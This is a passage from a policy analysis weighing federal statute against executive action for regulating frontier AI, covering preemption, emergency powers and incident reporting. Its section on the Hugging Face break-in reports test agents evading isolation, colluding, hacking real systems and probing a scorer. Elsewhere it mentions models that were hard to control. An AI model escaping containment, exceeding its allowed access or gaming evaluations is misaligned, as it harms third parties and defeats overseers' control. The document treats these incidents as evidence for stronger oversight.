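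White House advisers had to draft a proposal for Congress to pass a law preempting conflicting state laws. The proposal had to leave certain areas to the states, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the Justice Department can still sue over state laws in those areas.

### What the order has achieved

The order named one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unfairly disadvantage protected groups. Colorado has since repealed the law and replaced it with a milder one, which the White House can count as a political success. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed version. The repeal left a court with little reason to rule on the order's arguments, so the litigation over the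 law is unlikely to settle how far a president can go in setting aside state AI laws.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) that the judge had not yet decided whether to block the law.

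Neither case concerns catastrophic risk, and the order did not deter states from legislating on it. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois enacted the country's first audit requirement in July. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March, as CSIS notes. In them, the administration asks Congress to preempt existing and future state AI laws, which only Congress can do.

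The state laws themselves give the executive branch a more promising route. All three let state officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. In California and New York, even a federal guidance document can qualify. A federal agency could therefore give developers one reporting deadline without a new act of Congress, if the states agreed. Illinois would even accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

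SB 53 also lets the executive branch set aside part of the law through a private agreement. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract barred a company from disclosing an incident, the contract would probably prevail. California may have intended this exception only to avoid interfering with classified work.

### What Congress has been offered

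In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as those against fraud.

The sponsors presented this as a trade. A document from Representative Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, called the three frontier laws "federalized" because the draft would have put similar duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing a law and preempting it.

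Bullock argues that the freeze would have reached much further than those three laws. No federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows exactly how courts would read it. They would probably look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rules, which included a ban on sales of the meat. If so, a state could not save a rule about training by rewriting it as a rule about release. Bullock expects the draft would have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. It might also have overridden laws on children's chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

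The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was narrower and would have displaced state rules on three functions rather than on AI development as a whole. That is closer to what Bullock would accept, which is replacing states' catastrophic-risk rules with stronger federal ones on the same subjects. The later revision and the SAFE AI Act's outline both leave stronger state laws in place. ARI would limit preemption to the specific tasks Congress takes over and would still let people sue a developer that has complied with the federal rules.

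### One rulebook or several?

People on both sides want a federal law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Springfield Business Journal. The two sides disagree over whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than the federal ones.

Supporters of a single rulebook have a good practical case. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also has far more expertise. Bullock notes that the Illinois act gives no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and doubts that any state could run a complex programme for out-of-state technology companies as well as the Commerce Department could. And catastrophic risks such as attacks on power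 grids are a national problem.

The argument that state AI laws burden start-ups is stronger against other state laws than against these three, so Congress has a reason to deal with the others separately.

Opponents of preemption worry most about laws that states haven't passed yet. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". States passed three frontier laws in about a year while Congress passed none. If models become much more dangerous in 2027, a state barred from acting would have to wait for Congress or for the freeze to end.

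A federal minimum would avoid most of the danger. Developers would still have to track stricter state laws, but they would have one main set of rules, and state provisions for accepting federal reports would remove some of the duplication. Full preemption makes more sense for tasks where one national rule works better than several state ones, such as licensing evaluators or testing models with classified information.

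### If a court strikes down the federal law

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, a provision telling courts to keep the rest of a statute if they find one part invalid. California's and New York's frontier laws both have one.

Without such a clause, a court has to work out what Congress would have wanted, and it usually keeps as much of the law as it can. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers company accounting, has no severability clause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the act's limit on firing members of an accounting board but left the board in place. In 2018, however, the Court struck down an entire federal law on sports betting after finding one part unconstitutional.

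If a court found that Congress had given private reviewers too much government power, or had let the wrong person appoint the under secretary, the consequences would depend on which parts of the act it struck down. Removing only the faulty part might do little damage. If the court struck down the whole act, the state laws would apply again unless the states had repealed them. The worst result would be for the court to strike down the developers' duties but keep the preemption of state law, because neither federal nor state rules would be in force on those subjects. States could challenge that outcome, since the Supreme Court held in the betting case that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties.

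An ordinary severability clause would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because it would direct the court to save whatever it could, including the preemption. States need a clause that ends preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties that replaced their laws. This would not help if the duties failed under the First Amendment, which also binds the states. The revised FRONTIER Act reduces the risk by leaving stronger state laws in force throughout, but any bill that restores broad preemption should include such a clause.

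## Which route makes the rules more predictable?

A statute would make the rules more predictable, largely because they would have to be published. In June 2026 Anthropic could not look up what finding would justify taking a model offline, how long the order could last or who would hear an appeal. The FRONTIER Act would settle most of those questions if it passed. An administration could settle many of them without Congress by publishing its criteria, but it couldn't bind the next administration, or even itself for long.

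### Four powers to stop a product at once

Existing law lets officials act on medicines, aircraft and exports before anyone else reviews their decisions, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would do the same for AI models. The four powers differ in what the official must find and how soon someone else can review that finding.

| | Commerce letter | Medicines suspension | Aviation emergency order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
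|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The health secretary personally | The FAA's administrator | The commerce secretary personally |
| Finding needed | A national security ground under export law, with no duty to show the evidence | An "imminent hazard to the public health" | An opinion that a safety emergency requires immediate action | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding |
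| Notice beforehand | None | None required | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time |
| Time limit | None | None; the order can last until the ordinary withdrawal procedure ends | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Hearing | None | Afterwards, on an expedited schedule | Certificate holders can appeal to the NTSB, which normally has 60 days; a grounding goes straight to court | The developer has 10 days to ask, and the secretary has 30 days to decide |
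| Court | Only claims that the order is wholly outside the statute or unconstitutional | Ordinary review in a federal court | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | Constitutional claims at once; ordinary review only after a final order |

On paper, the medicines and aviation powers aren't much tighter than the Commerce letter. "Imminent hazard" is vague, the FAA's administrator can act on an opinion alone, and neither order expires on a fixed date. Yet a drug company has a fair idea of what could force a product off the market overnight, because the emergency power is an exception to a detailed standard the company has already had to meet, and a judge explained what "imminent" means in the phenformin case. Commerce's letter had no such standard behind it because no law defined a safe model, so nobody could tell how far Fable had fallen short.

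*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that officials might have been using. The first is whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools do. The second is whether it has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic based its argument on the first test. If officials were applying the second, its comparison with other models was irrelevant, and Anthropic had no way of knowing that. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second test, which is much easier to apply because they don't have to track what every other model can do. CAISI already tests models, but Hoefer finds no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

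Section 8 would provide some of that predictability. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order would have to describe the conduct that created the risk "with reasonable particularity", give a timeline for compliance, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The secretary would have to apply published test methods, if any exist, before making a final finding. But section 8 doesn't require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary could keep more discretion by not doing so.

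A developer could work out how long a provisional order might last. If it asked for a hearing on the day the order arrived, the secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the order would lapse seven days after that unless a final order replaced it. The wait for a judge is harder to predict, because a developer can ordinarily sue only after the secretary issues a final order, and the secretary chooses whether to issue one. If the evidence was weak, the secretary could let the provisional order expire after 45 days and never have to defend it, except against a constitutional claim. If a developer sued over a final order, the court would have 10 days to set a schedule, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

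Customers get less from all four powers, none of which guarantees them a warning. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls entirely through letters to Anthropic, with no notice to the businesses that depended on the models. The law firm advises customers to make suppliers promise to pass on any threat of export action, and to demand proof that a supplier can move them to another model. These clauses are sensible, but customers also need some idea of how long an outage could last. A hospital could insist on 45 days of cover and get a price for it, but it would struggle to get a price for cover during a suspension that lasts until the commerce secretary is satisfied. Final orders under section 8 have no overall time limit either, because the secretary can keep renewing them. However, the secretary would have to publish them, so the hospital would learn that the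 outage was going to last.

Section 8 would also let the secretary exempt particular users or uses. When Califano suspended phenformin in 1977, he gave patients 90 days to switch to another treatment. A commerce secretary could similarly give hospitals and utilities time to switch models, but wouldn't have to.

### What published criteria are worth

The best evidence that clear standards matter comes from medical devices. When a company invents a new kind of device, it applies to the FDA before anyone has settled how to test it. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that these pioneers waited 34 per cent longer for approval than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern roughly estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

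Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which counts against the obvious explanation that reviewers need longer to understand a new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code, and these were still delayed even though the agency had years of experience with defibrillators.

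Approval times fell when the FDA published guidance on what it wanted to see. Stern looked at guidance for nine devices, and after the guidance came out, applicants won approval about 40 per cent faster, a saving of 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews puts the saving at 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents and 2.8 months for heart valves.

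Nine devices is a small sample, and some of the improvement might have come without the guidance, since the FDA may publish it just when its reviewers have worked out how to judge a device. Quicker decisions also aren't necessarily better. Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found a correlation between shorter reviews of high-risk heart devices and reports of adverse events. Still, the defibrillator case makes it hard to blame the delays on inexperience alone, and there is similar evidence from nanomedicine. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process* found that uncertainty over the FDA's approach slowed that field's move from research to technical applications, particularly on emerging topics.

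Unpredictable rules burden small companies more than large ones. In Stern's data, small companies made up between 7 and 17 per cent of device pioneers, compared with 36 to 55 per cent in pharmaceuticals, where the rules are older and more settled. Frontier AI is expensive for other reasons, so clearer rules won't bring in many new developers. But an unpublished framework hurts a small developer more than it hurts OpenAI, because OpenAI got to comment on the draft.

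Stern's results support publishing the criteria, whether Congress or the president writes them, because FDA guidance isn't a statute. The agency wrote it and could change it without Congress. The White House could probably get much of the benefit next week by releasing the unclassified parts of its framework.

It is harder to establish whether unclear policy also reduces investment. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built an index by using a computer to count articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". As a check, people read 12,000 articles, and an index based on their readings closely tracked the computer's. When uncertainty rose, companies that sold more to the government cut their investment relative to other companies. Across the whole economy, a rise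 in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 came before a fall of about 6 per cent in gross investment.

Baker and his co-authors don't claim that the uncertainty caused the fall, since governments change policy more when the economy is already in trouble. But the theory behind the result is plausible. A company has a reason to wait until it knows the rules before making an investment that is very expensive to undo, such as a data centre.

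The study is not evidence in favour of Congress either. Its search terms include "Congress" and "legislation", and two of the index's spikes came during the debt ceiling dispute of 2011 and the "fiscal cliff" fight of late 2012, when Congress and the White House nearly failed to agree on a budget. The study is a good reason to want settled rules, but it gives little reason to trust legislators to settle them on time.

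### What survives a change of president

The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order. Its members, from government and industry, investigated major cyber incidents much as the NTSB investigates crashes, though without a statute or the power to demand evidence. In late 2024 they began investigating Salt Typhoon, a China-linked group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies.

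On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI, the acting homeland security secretary ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that he dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) but left the board's future open. The board's investigation stopped, and the department had not revived the board by July 2026.

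The department lost the board's experience as well as a report. One dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former member who later read Amazon's report on Fable for Anthropic, expected any successors to start the Salt Typhoon review from scratch (both spoke to Axios for *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). In March 2025 the department announced the end of several more committees, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

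Agencies backed by statute have lasted much longer. The FDA has approved medicines since 1938, the FAA dates from 1958, and the NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation for about half a century. A president who dislikes one of these agencies can change its leaders and priorities but needs Congress to abolish it.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board two years after Congress created it, using a power to reorganise the government that Congress had also given him. The agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI let government scientists test their models have no statute of their own, but they outlasted the change of president in 2025 because both sides still wanted them. A statute would help protect CAISI, which a future commerce secretary could otherwise close quickly.

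### Where a statute leaves things open

Passing the FRONTIER Act would settle the deadlines and penalties immediately, but developers wouldn't know what their safety frameworks had to contain until the new under secretary wrote the regulations. The bill allows 180 days for that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the under secretary would have a significant number of discretionary duties.

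Courts would then review the rules. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to the agency's view, and they must respect discretion that Congress has clearly given the agency.

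A new administration can no longer replace one reasonable definition with another and expect the courts to accept it, so a definition should last longer once a court has settled it. But until then, a developer can't safely rely on what the agency tells it. If the under secretary announced that a model that escapes its test environment counts as a "loss of control", a company could follow that guidance for two years and then see a rival persuade a judge that it was wrong.

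Congress can avoid much of this by naming the terms an agency may define. The FRONTIER Act does so for "substantial modification", the change to a model that triggers a new transparency report. Its rulemaking section has no such instruction for "loss of control" or "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Narrow authority may reassure companies that fear an ambitious regulator, but it leaves the meaning of these two terms to be settled in a lawsuit, at a time nobody can predict, rather than in a regulation that everyone could read in advance.

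*Loper Bright* probably offers little help to a company that receives an export letter. The Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agency decisions, and Congress exempted export controls from most of that law.

The other recent ruling concerns which officials can be independent of the president. Congress had long let presidents dismiss members of certain commissions only for cause, meaning inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by a 6–3 vote in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable by the president. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, said the majority had upset more than a century of practice.

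The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, which the Court upheld the same day it decided *Slaughter*. The president could very likely also remove members of an AI commission at will if it had power to write binding rules or sue developers. The same might be true of the NTSB. It has no power over aircraft designs, but it decides appeals from pilots and airlines whose certificates the FAA has suspended, and the Court treats deciding such cases as executive power. The independent check on FAA emergency orders is therefore weaker than it was a year ago.

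The ruling changes little in the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors gave the emergency power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president could always dismiss. It does rule out the obvious alternative, a commission of experts whom the president could not dismiss at will. Congress may still be able to protect members of a body that exercises no executive power. An AI accident investigator that only gathered and published facts might qualify, so Congress could perhaps create a better-protected version of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

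Congress can also still control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, so that a commission split between the parties could not act without at least one minority-party member. A president would find it hard to turn such a commission against a disfavoured company. But the commission might also fail to act during an attack, so these requirements are a poor fit for emergency powers and more suitable for routine standards. Deadlines, written findings and court review do not have this drawback, and they matter more after *Slaughter* because they bind an official whether or not the president can fire that official.

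Courts can also suspend a statute before deciding whether it is valid. This happened in 2024 to parts of California's social media law, and AI developers could bring a similar First Amendment claim. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges can generally block a law only for the parties who sued. The FRONTIER Act's top level would cover perhaps five companies, so one could win a temporary exemption from duties that still bound its four competitors. A president's measures face the same risk, as the emergency tariffs showed. But a developer that has spent a year preparing to comply with a statute has more to lose when a judge suspends it.

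### Keeping a law current without unsettling it

President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the training threshold of 10^26 operations. The order has been revoked, but three state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. A fixed number makes the rules predictable, but it becomes a less accurate measure of a model's capabilities every year as training becomes more efficient.

The mildest remedy is a scheduled review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether to raise them and publish the reasons. This keeps the rules fairly predictable, because companies know when a change might come. But the review could achieve little, because the thresholds can only go up. If it found that smaller models had become dangerous, the under secretary could publish that conclusion but could not lower the thresholds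 to cover them.

Letting the threshold fall as well as rise would make it more useful but less predictable. The bill already limits this unpredictability by delaying changes. A change couldn't take effect until 180 days after the final regulation was published, and it would apply only to obligations that arose afterwards. If the threshold were lowered under the same rule, a newly covered developer would have six months to prepare. However, a small, dangerous model could be in use for six months or more before the law covered it.

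Models outgrow tests within months, so tests need to change faster than thresholds do, and Congress has little choice but to delegate them. The FRONTIER Act would delegate some of this work to the outside reviewers. To get a licence, a reviewer would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. This is a clever way to keep the law current without new legislation. But two licensed reviewers could use different tests, so a developer that failed with one might have passed with the other.

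Aviation law handles a similar problem by fixing the rules for an airliner on the day the manufacturer applies for certification, normally for five years. Five years would be far too long for AI, but an agency could freeze the rules for a single model from the start of its review until its release. The developer would then know what the model had to meet, and the agency could still improve the tests for the next one. The agency would need an exception for a test that turned out to miss something serious, and companies would have to accept that the exception might apply to them.

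A sunset clause goes furthest, because the law expires unless Congress renews it. The case for one is stronger after *Slaughter*. Justice Gorsuch observed there that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency, since a president would probably veto any loss of his own authority. With an expiry date, a president who wanted to keep the power would have to persuade Congress to renew it. The FDA's user-fee programme has had an expiry date since it began in 1992, and Congress has renewed it every five years.

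An expiration date meant to make Congress reconsider a law can instead leave companies subject to emergency powers for years, as happened with export controls. The Export Administration Act expired in 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For those 17 years, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and renewing the declaration every year, under the same 1977 law that Trump later used for his tariffs.

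The same thing could happen with section 8. If the whole section expired, the clause making it the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk would expire too, and Commerce could go back to acting by letter. If Congress kept that clause and let the rest lapse, nobody could lawfully stop a model on that ground. A mandatory review followed by a guaranteed vote in each house would avoid both outcomes, although one Congress can't really force the next to hold the vote.

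## Which route protects the public better?

A statute would probably protect the public better, because it could reach dangers that companies overlook or prefer not to report. Executive action works well when a company tells officials about a danger and wants their help, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026 when they reported weaknesses they had found in the cryptography that protects the internet. That cooperation was missing in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during internal tests that no federal official had a clear right to inspect. A law would protect the public best if it kept the executive's speed and covered models before release.

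### Two kinds of mistake

Officials can mistakenly release a dangerous model or block a harmless one. The second mistake is harder to see, because nobody records the attacks that a hospital's security team would have prevented with a model it couldn't use. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group of security researchers, argues that the June order did this kind of damage. Independent and open-source developers, many of them not American, had come to rely on AI coding agents because attackers were exploiting newly reported flaws increasingly quickly. The group helped draft the open letter against the order, so it was hardly neutral, but its members understand security work.

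Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if it stays available, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent in that case, and *C* the loss to everyone who could no longer use it. Stopping the model is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, so an official should stop it only if *p* is greater than *C* / *H*.

In a hypothetical case, stopping a model costs $500 million and would prevent a disaster that would cause $20 billion of harm. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 2.5 per cent, so an official who puts the probability at 2 per cent should not stop it.

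Better evidence changes the probability. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and a test catches 16 of them but also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous (16 out of 114), and an unflagged one has a less than half a per cent chance. The official should now stop the flagged models, even though about six in seven are harmless.

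Speed and review change the threshold.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of the stop | Harm it would prevent | Stop the model if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials act at once, with no review | $500 million | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| Officials act after three-quarters of the harm has happened | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% |
| Officials act at once, and a fair review ends mistaken stops in a fifth of the time | About $100 million | $20 billion | 0.5% |

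In this example, review lets officials act on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm. This advantage shrinks if reviewers also often allow the release of dangerous models.

*H* counts only the harm that the stop would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another model, as Anthropic argued about Fable, *H* may be close to zero however alarming the skill is. *H* also falls towards zero once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. Today's tests can't measure *p* with any precision, so we can't use the formula to decide a real case, but it helps show what each route can contribute.

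### The case for acting first

An administration can act within hours. It can use intelligence that it can't safely show a company, such as evidence that a foreign spy agency is already using a model. It can also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress last passed a law.

The cryptography findings provide a test of these arguments. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed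 to withstand future quantum computers.

Officials had already acted on the reports. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer encryption. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. Publishing everything at once could have helped attackers, and saying nothing would have left people relying on weak encryption for longer. Officials and companies avoided both extremes without a new law.

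The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, might have done worse. The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and none covers a model finding a mathematical weakness while doing what researchers asked. The government might have learned of the findings only from the developer's next quarterly report on internal use. This is good evidence for the executive's argument that legislators can't list every danger in advance.

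The public part went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how bad the problem was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. Officials had a reason to hide the details, but they could still have agreed in advance on who would speak and how to describe the severity.

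Accounts also differ on what the government asked for in private. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been holding off since October. The sources also said the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

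Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. The joint statement is less supportive of a pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, a long pause prevents little harm and delays the discovery of other weaknesses. A short pause while officials work out whom to warn is easier to defend.

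The NSA is also an awkward choice for this decision. It protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit when a weakness goes unfixed. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. The NSA's public advice to abandon vulnerable encryption quickly suggests that it put protection first this time. But if a company disagreed with the NSA about a pause, it would have no published rule to rely on, and the NSA would have no obvious law to enforce if the company refused.

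The episode shows that discretion can work quickly with willing companies, but it doesn't reveal how many findings other companies have kept to themselves. Even the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI reported "promptly" is hard to check, because they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery.

### The case for a right to look

Congress could require every large developer to test its models and hand over the results, including developers who would never volunteer. It could pay for enough government testers to read those results. It could also make officials apply the same rules to every company and explain their decisions, so that a developer's safety obligations depend less on its relationship with the White House.

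The strongest evidence for these powers is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got around the controls, cooperated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that it never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

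A check at release, such as the review under Order 14409, would have come too late to prevent this, and the main model would never have received one.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, fixed the problems it found, and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

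A statutory reporting deadline alone might have changed little. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and announced it the next day, well within the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act would allow. The deadline would have mattered only if the May or June warnings counted as a loss of control, which is unclear. The bill's outside reviewers could have examined internal tests, but they might not have been on site in June. A permanent on-site examiner would have had a better chance of catching the problem, though OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings and misjudged them.

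A duty to isolate risky tests and stop them when isolation fails would have been more useful, because engineers can check isolation before a test begins without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. Representative Subramanyam's proposed containment amendment is therefore a better response to this incident than another rule about release.

A statute would also have changed the investigation that followed. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment and reported no important redactions beyond those they described. That was unusually open for a company in a crisis. But OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, and the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The public most needs to know why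 the early warnings didn't lead to action and whether the fixes will work. METR, which employs two of the investigators, has since called for independent investigations of root causes. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator with a legal right to documents wouldn't have to negotiate which questions to ask.

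In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed its past evaluations, according to an article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* page. A law requiring developers to report only the incidents they knew about would not have covered these three until the review found them.

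The administration's main public response was a voluntary commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "police yourselves". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". The commitment does include outside evaluators, and it came within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement, whereas a statute would protect the public only if Congress passed it.

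### Models that may never be released

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, and others may be less worried, but neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

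Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but much less from a model that escapes during its developer's own tests. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A law that required approval only for release could make this problem worse. A developer that needed permission to sell a model but not to use it for its own research would have a reason to keep it inside the company, where fewer people can see what goes wrong. The developer could still benefit enormously from the model, for example by using it to build its successor.

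Existing executive powers are poorly suited to this situation. The review under Order 14409 is voluntary and designed for models that are going to be released. Commerce could probably use export controls to keep a developer's foreign employees away from the weights, but excluding them wouldn't make a dangerous test safer. An informal request might work, as one reportedly did with cryptography research, but officials would first have to know that the model exists.

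A statute can attach duties to training a model or to what the model can do, even if no one outside the developer ever uses it. The worked example suggests that officials should need less evidence to pause a risky internal test than to withdraw a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Pausing an internal test mostly delays research, since no hospital or software company loses a tool it depends on, and the pause comes before attackers can get the model. But officials will struggle to get any evidence because only the developer sees these models, so regular outside access is more important than an emergency power. The argument for pausing on less evidence weakens if pauses last long enough for less careful developers abroad to catch up.

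### What could go wrong with a statute

Congress may write a poor standard, and correcting it could take years. Lieu's kill switch bill, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, is an embarrassing example. Its emergency power would generally not cover incidents during red teaming or other structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the break-in might not qualify, because it began in an internal evaluation. The drafters presumably, and sensibly, didn't want to punish companies for finding problems in tests, but they could have achieved that by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

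Officials can adopt a bad standard too. AI Village argues, much as Amodei did, that nobody could consistently apply a requirement for perfect resistance to jailbreaks. If that was the standard behind the June order, it was a poor one that nobody outside the government could read and object to. By contrast, critics found the flaw in the kill switch bill before it became law. Congress could reduce the risk by putting the purpose of each duty in the statute and leaving the technical tests to regulations.

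Industry capture is harder to prevent. The leading developers know the most about their models, and legislators will rely on them for advice. Khan's warning about tests that the industry designs applies especially to internal use, because there are no customers or outside researchers to notice a bad test. But the White House framework has the same weakness. Congress could limit developers' influence by funding testers whose access to the models doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill.

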